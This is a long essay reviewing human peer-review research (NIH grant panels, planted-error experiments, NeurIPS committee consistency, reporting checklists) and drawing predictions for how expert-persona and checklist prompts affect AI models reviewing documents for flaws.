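Changing the titles in a persona prompt should make little difference to how well a model tells flawed points from sound ones. "You are a full professor" should do no better than "You are an assistant professor", and adding an editorial board seat or a record of grants shouldn't reliably help. If any title helps, it is most likely one that implies training in statistics or epidemiology, though human reviewers with that training had only a small and inconsistent advantage. The studies don't predict what happens when a developer removes the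 persona, because almost everyone in them had some relevant training.

Developers should choose reviewer prompts by their measured detection and false alarm rates on documents with known flaws. How often the model rejects work under a prompt is a poor substitute. Even good human reviewers change over the years, so the best prompt for one model may not be the best for its successor.

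## What subject knowledge adds and how it biases judgement

Nearly everyone in the studies of credentials knew the field, so those studies couldn't measure how much that knowledge helps. Suppose a manuscript reports that a diabetes drug sharply lowered patients' HbA1c within a week. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, so it can't fall far in a week, whatever the drug does. A junior doctor who knows this can catch the error, which a professor who has forgotten it will probably miss.

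People who know a field well also have favourite theories, rivals, and colleagues whose work they admire. It is therefore useful to distinguish information (whatever helps a reviewer tell good work from bad) from bias (a leaning for or against some work regardless of its quality). A reviewer can acquire both during the same years in the same field, which makes them hard to measure separately.

### Grant panels at the NIH

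In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li analysed decisions on 93,558 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of active scientists score the applications, and the NIH funds them almost strictly in order of score.

Li counted a committee member as close to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. This measure reflects shared subject matter more than friendship, because NIH rules already keep co-authors, advisers and colleagues out of the discussion and the vote.

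Comparing applicants who have more close reviewers with those who have fewer would be misleading, because committee members cite good scientists more often, and good scientists also tend to write better proposals. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), an earlier draft of the study, explains how the committees' structure helps. About 17 of the 30 reviewers at an average meeting are permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and the rest are temporary. The two groups are similar as scientists, and many people serve in both roles at different times. But permanent members have more influence. They typically assess eight to ten applications before the discussion, while temporary members assess one or two, and they attend the discussion of every application.

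Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting whose work had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent reviewers. These applicants had similar records, so a difference in their success should mostly reflect the influence of the reviewers who know their work.

Li also needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications. Applicants for these grants have usually done much of the research already, and they often publish it even if the NIH rejects the application. Li matched the title of each application with papers that the applicant published within a year of the meeting, which is probably too soon for the grant to have paid for them. Li then measured the application's quality by the number of citations those papers had received by 2008.

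With these measures, Li could estimate an equation that looks roughly like this once the control variables are left out:

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × quality × closeness

The coefficient c measures bias, because it is how much closeness changes an applicant's chances at any level of quality. The coefficient d measures information, because it is the extra effect that quality has on the decision when an influential reviewer knows the area. In signal detection theory, a bias in favour of close applicants lowers the threshold for approving their proposals, and information improves discrimination between strong and weak proposals.

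Li found that subject knowledge both biased committees and helped them judge quality. On average, 21.4% of applications scored well enough for funding. Bias raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points for each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant. Committees also responded more strongly to quality when one permanent member had cited the applicant than when one temporary member had. An increase of one standard deviation in quality (51 citations) raised the chance of funding by 1.6 percentage points with the permanent member and 0.7 points with the temporary one.

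A close reviewer may want a weak proposal to succeed but can also see what is wrong with it, so bias helps the applicant while information hurts. Among the quarter of applications with the lowest measured quality, closeness to permanent members made no reliable difference. In the highest quarter, where bias and information both help, each additional close permanent member added roughly 1.5 to 2 points.

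Li then simulated committees treating applicants close to permanent members as strangers, which removes both the bias and the information. The funded projects would have earned about 3% fewer citations, so by this measure the information helped funding decisions slightly more than the bias hurt them. Keeping the information while removing the bias would be better, but Li says in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that this is a much harder problem.

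Citations are a crude measure of quality. At least three quarters of the applications, funded and unfunded alike, scored zero, because the applicant had no matching paper or nobody had cited it. Citations may also reflect the same tastes as the committee's decisions. If members of a fashionable subfield fund each other's projects and cite each other's papers, favouritism will look like good judgement. Li's comparison reduces this problem because it holds constant the number of reviewers who had cited each applicant.

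Even with a knowledgeable member in an influential position, committees were not very good at picking the projects that would later do well, since a gain of 1.6 points per standard deviation of quality is small. Li's 2013 draft also estimated that in the worst quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to be funded.

### Specialists who score their own field lower

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite bias. They ran a competition for medical research proposals at a leading university and randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Applicants and evaluators were anonymous to each other. They measured an evaluator's closeness to a proposal by how much its subject overlapped with the evaluator's own publications.

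Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals closer to their own expertise. Proposals were assigned at random, so specialists did not get systematically worse ones than other evaluators. This is good evidence that closeness itself lowered the scores.

Boudreau and colleagues preferred to explain the pattern by the limits of what people can know and think through when they judge a new idea. A specialist can think of more ways for a familiar kind of project to fail, and nobody has much experience to draw on when judging a very novel one. They also considered whether evaluators whose expertise was further from the proposal were guessing, but guesses would scatter the scores without lowering specialists' scores. The pattern did not fit self-interest either.

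*Tough Crowd*, by the science journalist Joshua Krisch, describes a similar result. Stephen Gallo of the American Institute of Biological Sciences and colleagues (2016) found that the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best. In that study, the seniority of reviewers and applicants could also affect how expertise related to scores.

### Why one study found generosity and the other severity

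Li and Boudreau's group measured different kinds of closeness. In Li's study, an NIH reviewer who had cited an applicant had already found that person's work useful, and could see whose proposal it was. In the experiment by Boudreau's group, evaluators read anonymous proposals on familiar topics. They might have thought an approach was wrong, but they couldn't easily favour a person or a group of laboratories.

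Evidence from journal reviewing also suggests that reviewers are more generous to work that shares their approach. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) examines reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at PLOS ONE, a journal that asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. Reviewers' scores rose by about 0.11 points, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer they were to a manuscript's authors in the network of people who had written papers together.

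Distant reviewers were also more favourable than very distant ones, although neither had much to gain, so the effect probably doesn't come entirely from reviewers helping their friends. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that scientists from different schools of thought disagree about what good work looks like. A reviewer might therefore be lenient towards work from the same school and strict towards other work on the same topic. None of these studies varied topic and school separately, so this remains a plausible guess.

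The studies also measured different outcomes. Li analysed committee decisions after a discussion, and Boudreau's group analysed individual scores. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* suggests that discussion doesn't make people kinder, so this difference may not explain why the NIH results look more generous. In experiments with 369 evaluators and 97 projects, people who saw other evaluators' scores were more likely to lower their own after seeing lower scores than to raise them after seeing higher ones. How close the other evaluators' expertise was to their own made no measurable difference. But committee discussion involves more than sharing scores, and an enthusiastic permanent member may persuade people in ways that sharing scores can't.

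The low scores that specialists gave in Boudreau's experiment may partly reflect real problems that others missed, rather than just higher expectations for work in a familiar area. The scores alone don't distinguish these explanations, but Li had a measure of later success to help separate them.

### The same paper with a different result or author

The grant studies measured scores and decisions, so they don't show whether close reviewers find more errors. Three experiments on journal reviewing address this more directly. Each gave comparable groups of reviewers nearly the same paper, but varied something that should not affect the quality of the work. Differences between the groups' reviews are therefore unlikely to come from what the reviewers knew.

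In an orthopaedic experiment by Seth Leopold and colleagues, reviewers found about twice as many planted errors in a manuscript reporting that the treatment made no difference as in one reporting that it worked. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises the published version, by Emerson and colleagues, which involved 210 reviewers from two journals. Reviewers also scored the identical methods section higher when the treatment appeared to work, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* (2010).

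In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney tested how reviewers respond to results that contradict their theory. He sent manuscripts to 75 reviewers, most of them behaviourist in outlook. The manuscripts all described the same experimental procedures, but some reported results that fitted the reviewers' presumed theory, some reported the opposite, and others had mixed results or none. Reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their theory, and rated the identical methods lower when they came with such results.

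Mahoney's study was mainly about scores, but the manuscripts also contained an unintended mistake, so the study also tested whether reviewers would detect it. Reviewers were much more likely to point out the mistake when the results contradicted their theory.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) varied the author's name shown to potential reviewers of a finance paper. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written the paper with Sabiou Inoua, a former doctoral student. Smith had more than 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42, according to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*. Invitations to review the paper for a real finance journal named only Smith, only Inoua or no author, and 821 people agreed to review it.

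More people agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, so the groups could have differed before anyone read the paper. To avoid this, the researchers also took people who had accepted an invitation that named no author and randomly assigned them to see Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither on the manuscript. The study measured reviewers' verdicts and did not count errors.

| Experiment and version of the paper | Errors reported | Scores or verdicts |
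|---|---|---|
| Emerson: treatment made no difference | 0.85 of 5 planted errors (17%) | Methods score 7.53; 80% recommended publication |
| Emerson: treatment worked | 0.41 of 5 planted errors (8%) | Methods score 8.24; 97% recommended publication |
| Mahoney: results against the reviewer's theory | 71% pointed out the accidental mistake | Lower ratings |
| Mahoney: results for the reviewer's theory | 25% pointed out the accidental mistake | Higher ratings |
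| Huber: little-known author named | Not counted | 65% recommended rejection |
| Huber: no author named | Not counted | 48% recommended rejection |
| Huber: Nobel laureate named | Not counted | 23% recommended rejection |

In Emerson's experiment, the direction of the result changed the detection rate by about nine percentage points, close to the 11 points that the self-taught training package added for BMJ reviewers on their second paper. The gap in Mahoney's study is much larger, but its size is very uncertain because it comes from a single mistake and groups of about 15 reviewers.

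Neither study shows that suspicion improves the ability to tell flawed work from sound work. Lowering the threshold for reporting a flaw by 0.44 standard deviations would be enough to raise detection from 8% to 17%, even if that ability stayed the same.

Other studies have found weaker effects of results on publication and reviewing. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real submissions to a medical journal. After adjustment for quality and other characteristics, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for papers with positive results (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96), which is consistent with either no bias or a considerable one. Discover describes a later field experiment at a psychology conference, which found smaller effects than most earlier, similar experiments. Its participants may have been unusually aware of publication bias and keen to treat null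 results fairly. The experiment by Emerson and colleagues may therefore overstate how much results affect other reviewers, especially those who have learned to watch for this bias.

In Huber's experiment, the author's name had a large effect on reviewers' verdicts, but how much of that effect was bias is less clear. A famous name is weak evidence that a paper is good, so a reviewer who can't fully judge the paper might reasonably give it some weight. But the name doesn't help the reviewer find errors, and this paper had the same errors whichever name was on it.

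The reviewers who saw Inoua's name rejected the paper more often, but they may not have found more of those errors. In the BMJ experiment by Godlee and colleagues, hiding the authors' names appeared to make reviewers more lenient without changing the number of weaknesses they reported. The direction of the effect was different there, which makes sense if a name can help or harm a paper depending on whose it is.

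### Knowing what to check and deciding to check it

Reviewers use subject knowledge to check a paper's claims, but their expectations affect which claims they check or complain about. To catch the impossible fall in HbA1c, a reviewer has to know what HbA1c measures and compare that with the claim. A reviewer who doesn't know this could distrust the paper, reread the sentence carefully and still find nothing wrong. A specialist who does know it but expects the drug to work might not make the comparison.

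This would explain how specialists can know more and still miss errors. Their knowledge gives them more ways to catch a mistake, but it also gives them firmer expectations about which results are right. The reviewers in Mahoney's study had presumably learned their theory through years of work, and it seems to have made them less likely to report a mistake in a paper that supported it.

Whether subject knowledge helps a reviewer more than it biases them should depend on the type of error. It helps most when spotting the error requires facts from outside the document, such as knowing that a measurement is impossible or that an earlier study had already answered the question. Any careful reader can find a percentage in the abstract that doesn't match the table, so catching that kind of error depends more on whether the reviewer has a reason to look.

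### Prediction for persona prompts

A persona cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. If a model has never learned what HbA1c measures, telling it "You are an endocrinologist" should not help it catch the HbA1c error. Stating in the prompt what HbA1c measures should help far more than any expert title.

However, a persona may also bring the stance and bias that people associate with the role. If so, a model prompted as a critic of a theory should report more errors in a paper that supports the theory than in an otherwise identical paper that contradicts it, and a model prompted as a supporter should do the reverse. Specialist personas may also be kinder or harsher to work in their own field than to work outside it, but the human studies conflict on which to expect.

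These shifts should affect scores and thresholds more than the ability to tell flawed work from sound work. To test this, developers can plant the same errors in two versions of a document that report opposite results, then compare detection and false alarm rates with and without the persona. The bias could be weaker in models than in people because a model has no career to protect and no rivals. It could also appear without a persona if the model learned from its training data to expect certain results to be right.

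## Why reviewers disagree and what a second reviewer adds

Journals and conferences usually use more than one reviewer. Two people with different knowledge and expectations should overlook different flaws, and the argument for persona panels depends on the same idea. But most research on reviewer disagreement measures whether reviewers reach the same verdict, which is easier to record than whether they notice the same flaws.

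### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 the organisers of the machine learning conference NeurIPS randomly chose about 10% of submissions and had two independent committees judge each one. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat of the experiment at the 2021 conference. The organisers assigned each chosen paper two area chairs, who oversee the reviews and recommend a decision, and twice the usual number of reviewers. They then split these people at random between two copies of the paper, without telling them that a second copy existed.

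| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged by two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers with opposite decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Opposite decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The disagreement rate expected by chance depends on what share of papers the committees accept. In 2021 they accepted 22.7% on average. If both had picked that share at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of the papers. The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that.

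The 2021 figure of 23.0% counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public review scores to simulate second committees for ICLR, another machine learning conference, and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers. It found no robust trend between 2017 and 2025. When checked against the 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper, the simulation somewhat overstated how consistent the committees were.

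Many of the opposite decisions were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision that might reasonably have gone the other way, and if these cases count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. The organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. In 48% of the responses, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. Only 7% thought the other committee had been right. The responses covered about half of the disputed papers, and people may be reluctant to admit that their own committee was wrong.

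In other cases, one committee found a serious problem the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work. The conference normally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, but it rejected four such papers because of fatal flaws. For an editor who wants to find errors, these few cases matter more than the many borderline ones.

### How much the scores revealed about the papers

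Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, returned to the 2014 conference, which they had organised. They modelled each reviewer's score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers perceive + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

Variation in the three parts came to 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After removing differences in leniency, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. "Opinion" here covers both disliking the topic and finding a mistake in the proof.

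Cortes and Lawrence also checked the papers' citations after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but clear, at 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Accepted papers mostly had high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect. Citations also depend on fashion and how clearly a paper is written. Still, the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

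Agreement would not have shown that the committees chose well either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers based only on their number of references would agree perfectly and choose badly. Consistent errors may even be worse than inconsistent ones, because the same kind of good paper would be rejected every time.

### Agreement at journals and funders

Researchers often measure agreement on verdicts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

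kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The NeurIPS committees had a kappa of about 0.31 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021. For numerical scores, researchers use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between manuscripts. The rest comes from differences between reviewers and from chance.

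*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Agreement between reviewers was low, with an average kappa of 0.17 and an average intraclass correlation of 0.34. Larger studies tended to report less agreement, which suggests that journals were more likely to publish small studies if they found high agreement, so the true averages may be lower.

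*Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* (Kravitz, Franks and colleagues, 2010) reports a kappa of 0.11 for agreement between reviewers at the Journal of General Internal Medicine on whether to reject a manuscript. Reviewers recommended rejection in 28% of reviews, so two reviewers giving verdicts at random at that rate would agree about 60% of the time. The kappa implies that the real reviewers agreed about 64% of the time.

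Some researchers think this measure is too harsh, because when most verdicts are the same, chance agreement is already high and there is little room to exceed it. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of the German journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt International, used an alternative kappa and found substantial agreement about acceptance, though not about rejection. The choice of measure affects how poor 64% agreement looks, but reviewers at the Journal of General Internal Medicine still gave opposite verdicts about a third of the time.

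Grant reviewers disagree too. Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH review panels, had them score the same applications and found little agreement. This may help explain why scores are poor at distinguishing among good applications. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a reanalysis of NIH grants in which the scores picked out the top 2% but had almost no power to predict later success among the rest of the top 20%. Across the whole top 20%, the area under the curve was 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

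Reviewers seem to agree more often on weak applications than on strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top ones, and greater expertise made no real difference. Part of that gap would arise by chance when few applications are good enough to fund, because two strict reviewers will often reject the same application for unrelated reasons.

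### Opposite verdicts and different points

Two reviewers of an AI agent's report on an experiment may contradict each other or notice different problems. If one says that 40 test cases are too few and the other says that 40 are plenty, somebody has to decide who is right. But if one complains about the 40 test cases and the other notices that a percentage in the abstract doesn't match the table, an editor can put both points on one list, and the second reviewer has added something that the first missed.

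These situations can't be told apart by their scores. Two reviewers may also notice the same flaws and give different scores because one is stricter. Kravitz and colleagues found that strictness mattered a good deal. Recommendations by the same reviewer on different manuscripts had an intraclass correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.17 for recommendations by different reviewers on the same manuscript. The reviewer's identity was therefore a slightly better predictor of the recommendation than the manuscript was. Strictness had less effect on the NeurIPS scores, perhaps because the conference defined each point on its scale.

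Fiske and Fogg (1990) compared the criticisms in reviews of manuscripts submitted to psychology journals and found that two reviews of the same paper typically had no critical point in common. The reviewers seldom contradicted each other outright, and mostly wrote about different things.

A much larger analysis had a similar result. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split 2,319 reviews from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment into separate points and match those that meant the same thing. The reviews covered 298 accepted papers, each with reviews from two committees. Only 34% of the points also came up in the other committee's reviews, even when a vaguer or more detailed version counted as a match. Exact restatements made up 12%.

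Each paper had six to eleven reviewers, who together raised an average of 27 distinct points, and 81% of the points came up in only one review. One reviewer covered about 20% of the points, two covered 35% and three covered 48%, so the second reviewer added about three quarters as many points as the first.

But the list leaves out any flaw that every reviewer overlooked, so these percentages can't show how often reviewers miss the same flaws. Liu and colleagues estimated that further reviewers of the same kind would eventually raise about 90 points on a typical paper, of which one reviewer raises about 6%. Even that estimate leaves out anything this kind of reviewer would never mention. Researchers need to plant errors in papers to count what everyone missed.

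Some of the different points that reviewers raise may also not be real flaws. Liu and colleagues had a model, Grok 4.5, check the criticisms of 101 papers against the final manuscripts. The manuscripts clearly contradicted 18% of the points that could be checked directly. Some of these criticisms may have been fair when written, since authors could add missing material before publication. Agreement between the two committees was a poor guide to which criticisms were correct, since points that both raised were no more likely to hold up than points that only one raised.

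Two committees looking for something unusual can flag mostly different papers. In the NeurIPS 2021 ethics reviews, one committee flagged 23 of 882 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Together they flagged 42, nearly twice as many as either alone. Nobody established how many of the 42 deserved to be flagged, so the second committee may have added real concerns, false alarms or both.

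Some scholars therefore object to treating low agreement as a failure. Carole Lee's *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* argues that reviewers can differ for good reasons. Bornmann and colleagues quote a similar view, that too much agreement means some reviewers are redundant. This argument defends disagreement well when reviewers contribute different knowledge, but poorly when they disagree because one of them is always strict or was in a hurry.

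Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied grant reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that hand-picked subject experts disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what they had expected. The experts may have noticed different strengths and weaknesses, or they may just have held firmer opinions, and the scores fit both explanations.

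### The arithmetic of pooling

How much a panel gains depends on which errors its members miss. In the BMJ experiment, reviewers found 29% of the major planted errors in the first paper. Suppose that several such reviewers read the same paper and an editor combines their lists. For any one error, let p be the chance that a reviewer catches it. If the reviewers work independently, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the panel finds

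share of errors found = 1 − average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all the errors

If p is 29% for every error, three reviewers miss 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71, or 36%, and find 64%. But some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half are easy, with a 50% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 7.4% chance. One reviewer still finds about 29%. Three reviewers find 87.5% of the easy errors but only about 21% of the hard ones, or 54% overall. If all the reviewers catch exactly the same errors, extra reviewers add nothing.

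| Share of errors found | 1 reviewer | 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all errors equally hard | 29% | 50% | 64% | 97% |
| Independent, half easy and half hard | 29% | 45% | 54% | 77% |
| All miss the same errors | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

The second reviewer adds 21 percentage points in the top row, 16 in the middle row and none in the bottom row. An editor couldn't tell from a single review which row applies.

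Real human panels probably don't reach the top row, because some errors are harder to catch than others. BMJ reviewers caught biased randomization much more often than the other planted errors. The 50% and 7.4% are only illustrative, and the true spread could be narrower or wider.

A panel could also find more errors than the top row shows if its members divided the work. If each of three reviewers found 29% of the errors and no two found the same one, together they would find 87%. An editor might get closer to this by asking one person to check the statistics and another the references than by sending the paper to three people with the same habits.

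Combining reviewers' lists also combines their false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly criticizes 10% of the sound points, independently of the others, three reviewers will criticize 27% of them. When all errors are equally hard to find, d′ still rises from about 0.7 for one reviewer to about 1.0 for three. In the example with easy and hard errors, d′ stays at about 0.7. That panel finds nearly twice as many errors as a single reviewer, but a single reviewer with a lower threshold for criticizing could in theory do just as well.

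An editor could cut the false alarms by keeping only the points that at least two of the three reviewers raise, but this would also discard the errors that only one reviewer catches, which are the reason to add a second reviewer. In the case where all errors are equally hard to catch, false alarms fall to about 3%, but detection falls to 20%, less than one reviewer manages alone.

Area chairs at NeurIPS also appear to favor points that several reviewers raised. According to Liu and colleagues, their decision notes included 6% of the points raised by one reviewer, 27% of those raised by two and 57% of those raised by three or more. Whether the manuscript supported a point made no clear difference. An area chair who has to explain a decision in a few sentences may reasonably concentrate on common complaints, but someone who needs a full list of errors should check the points that only one reviewer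 raised instead of dropping them.

### Prediction for persona prompts

A persona panel should find more errors than a single reviewer only to the extent that its members miss different ones. If the personas change the tone and strictness of the reviews but the model keeps overlooking the same errors, the panel will find little more than one reviewer does, however diverse it sounds. Disagreement between the personas' scores is not evidence that the panel is working, because a harsh persona and a generous one can notice the same flaws and still score every paper differently.

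A second copy of a model should add less than a second human reviewer does, because the copies share their training and probably miss many of the same errors. Giving each copy a different checking instruction should reduce these shared misses more reliably than giving each a different expert title.

To test a panel of personas, developers should plant errors and count those that every member misses, then do the same for an equal number of runs with a single plain prompt. Repeated runs of the same prompt may turn up different errors, so only the additional errors the panel catches should be credited to the personas. The comparison should pool false alarms as well as detections.

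## Trials that gave reviewers a checklist or a role

An editor can tell one reviewer to check the statistics and another to check the references, which changes their tasks without changing who the reviewers are. Journals have tried checklists, reminders, training and mentors, and software engineers have asked reviewers to read from the perspective of a particular role. The results vary widely and seem to depend a lot on whether the instruction requires the reviewer to do something specific.

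### Beginners with a list of questions

CONSORT is a checklist of what a report of a randomized trial should contain, such as how the researchers generated the random sequence and who knew which patients got which treatment. Many medical journals endorse it, but the reports they publish often leave items out. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested whether beginners using a tool based on CONSORT would find these gaps more accurately than the journals' reviewers had.

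The tool, COBPeer, covers eight areas of CONSORT and breaks each into bullet points stating what the authors should report. The user has to answer yes or no to every bullet point, and one "no" marks the whole area as incomplete. To answer a ninth question, the user compares the manuscript with the public trial register to see whether the researchers switched the primary outcome, the main result that a trial sets out to measure.

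The 119 beginners were mostly doctors, and none had ever reviewed a manuscript about a randomized trial. After completing an online training module, each assessed one manuscript and was told to take no more than 30 minutes. The researchers compared these assessments with the journals' original reviews of the same 119 manuscripts, about 2.5 per manuscript. They credited the usual reviewers with finding a gap if any of them had raised it. Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers, who combine the results of many trials, decided what was missing from each manuscript. They counted a gap only if it would be a real barrier to using the trial in a systematic review.

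| | Beginners with COBPeer | Usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Real gaps reported, of 421 | 352 (84%) | 80 (19%) |
| Sound areas wrongly reported, of 650 | 241 (37%) | 131 (20%) |
| Discrimination (d′), calculated from these counts | about 1.3 | about 0 |
| Areas judged correctly per manuscript, of 9 | 6.39 | 5.03 |

A lower threshold for complaining can't explain the beginners' result, even though they raised nearly twice as many false alarms. The usual reviewers complained about 19% of the areas with a gap and 20% of those without one, so their complaints did not indicate where the gaps were. With a d′ of 0, they could have detected 84% of the gaps only by also criticizing 84% of the sound areas. A reviewer who called every area of every manuscript complete would have judged an average of 5.46 areas correctly, more than the usual reviewers did.

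The usual reviewers may have been able to find the gaps, but nobody had specifically asked them to check the reporting, and they had the rest of the paper to think about. The 19% measures what experts mention when they choose what to look at. An expert-persona prompt leaves the same choice to the model, so the comparison is useful here.

It is less useful for working out which part of the package helped. Chauvin and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two groups. The beginners had the tool, the training and a single task, and they knew they were taking part in research. The training alone probably didn't make them experts, since on average they answered only 60% of its practice questions correctly.

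The tool also worked much better for some questions than for others:

| Area | Detection rate: COBPeer | Detection rate: usual | False alarm rate: COBPeer | False alarm rate: usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 89% | 11% | 5% | 12% |
| How the random sequence was generated | 76% | 34% | 15% | 23% |
| How the sequence was concealed | 82% | 8% | 28% | 12% |
| Switched primary outcome | 61% | 11% | 23% | 2% |
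| Flow of participants through the trial | 92% | 18% | 79% | 21% |
| Harms | 97% | 10% | 92% | 25% |

Registration is the easiest to check, because the manuscript either gives the registration details or doesn't. On the random sequence too, the beginners found more gaps and raised fewer false alarms. On harms, however, they marked 97% of the incomplete manuscripts as incomplete, but also 92% of the complete ones.

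Some of these false alarms reflect a difference in standards. In COBPeer, an area failed if a single bullet point was missing, while the systematic reviewers let minor omissions pass. When the researchers asked the systematic reviewers to reconsider all 372 false alarms from both groups, they changed their minds about only eight. A developer who writes a checking instruction faces the same problem, because if the instruction requires every detail, even a minor omission will be reported as a flaw.

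COBPeer tests for omissions listed in advance, so a manuscript could pass all nine questions and still draw a conclusion that its results don't support.

### Mentioning a standard and requiring an answer

Giving reviewers only a checklist has had much less effect. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, ran a trial at Medicina Clínica, a Spanish medical journal. They randomly assigned manuscripts to the usual two clinical reviewers alone, with a statistician added, with a reporting checklist, or with both. Two evaluators who didn't know the assignments scored each manuscript before and after review on 36 items, for a total between 36 and 180.

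Manuscripts started with an average score of 84.5. Among the 115 manuscripts in the main analysis, adding a statistician improved the score by 5.5 points more than review without one (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). Sending the checklist added 0.9 points (−0.3 to 2.1), which is consistent with no effect. The covering letter described the checklist as a way to make the review easier and listed alternatives. Reviewers weren't asked to report whether they had used any checklist, so perhaps many never did.

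Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, ran two randomized trials with seven journals. One trial covered reports of trial results, and the other covered protocols, the published plans for trials. For half the manuscripts, the journal emailed reviewers brief descriptions of ten important items that authors often report badly. It told reviewers to check that the manuscript covered each item and to ask the authors for anything missing.

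The reminders made no clear difference to reporting in the 421 articles that the journals later published. Reports of results adequately covered 69.3% of the items with the reminder and 66.6% without it. For protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%.

A published article is a poor measure of what its reviewers noticed, though, because editors and authors also influence the text. Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, read the reviews of 533 manuscripts from these two trials. With the email reminder, at least one reviewer asked for clarification on 21.1% of the ten items, compared with 13.1% without it. Much of this effect didn't reach the published articles, because many of the extra requests concerned manuscripts that the journals rejected, and authors dealt adequately with only about 55% of the requests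 on accepted manuscripts.

Authors acted on requests from reminded reviewers about as often as on requests from the others (56% and 53%). This is weak evidence that the extra requests weren't just nitpicking, but Ramirez and colleagues did not measure how many were justified, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

Even with the email, reviewers queried only 0.9 of the ten items each, on average. Fewer than one in five manuscripts in the reminder group had a reviewer who mentioned checking the list. More than half the items in the published protocols were still inadequate, so the reviewers probably didn't mention most of the gaps.

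Two other trials made one person responsible for going through the checklist. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial, again at Medicina Clínica, in which a senior statistician gave some manuscripts an extra review. The statistician used the appropriate checklist and wrote a request for each missing or incomplete item. A typical request named the item and told the authors to give the dates of data collection or explain how they chose the sample size. The extra reviews contained 13.5 suggestions on average and took about 70 minutes each, including reading the paper.

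Of the manuscripts that received the extra review, 43% improved in overall quality, compared with 20% of those that had only conventional reviews. The main result, a gain of 0.25 points on a 5-point scale, was less certain because its 95% confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.54) included zero. Four manuscripts in the control group had received the extra review by mistake, which may have hidden part of the benefit. When the researchers grouped manuscripts by the reviews they actually received, the gain was 0.33 points (0.03 to 0.63), though that comparison was no longer strictly randomized.

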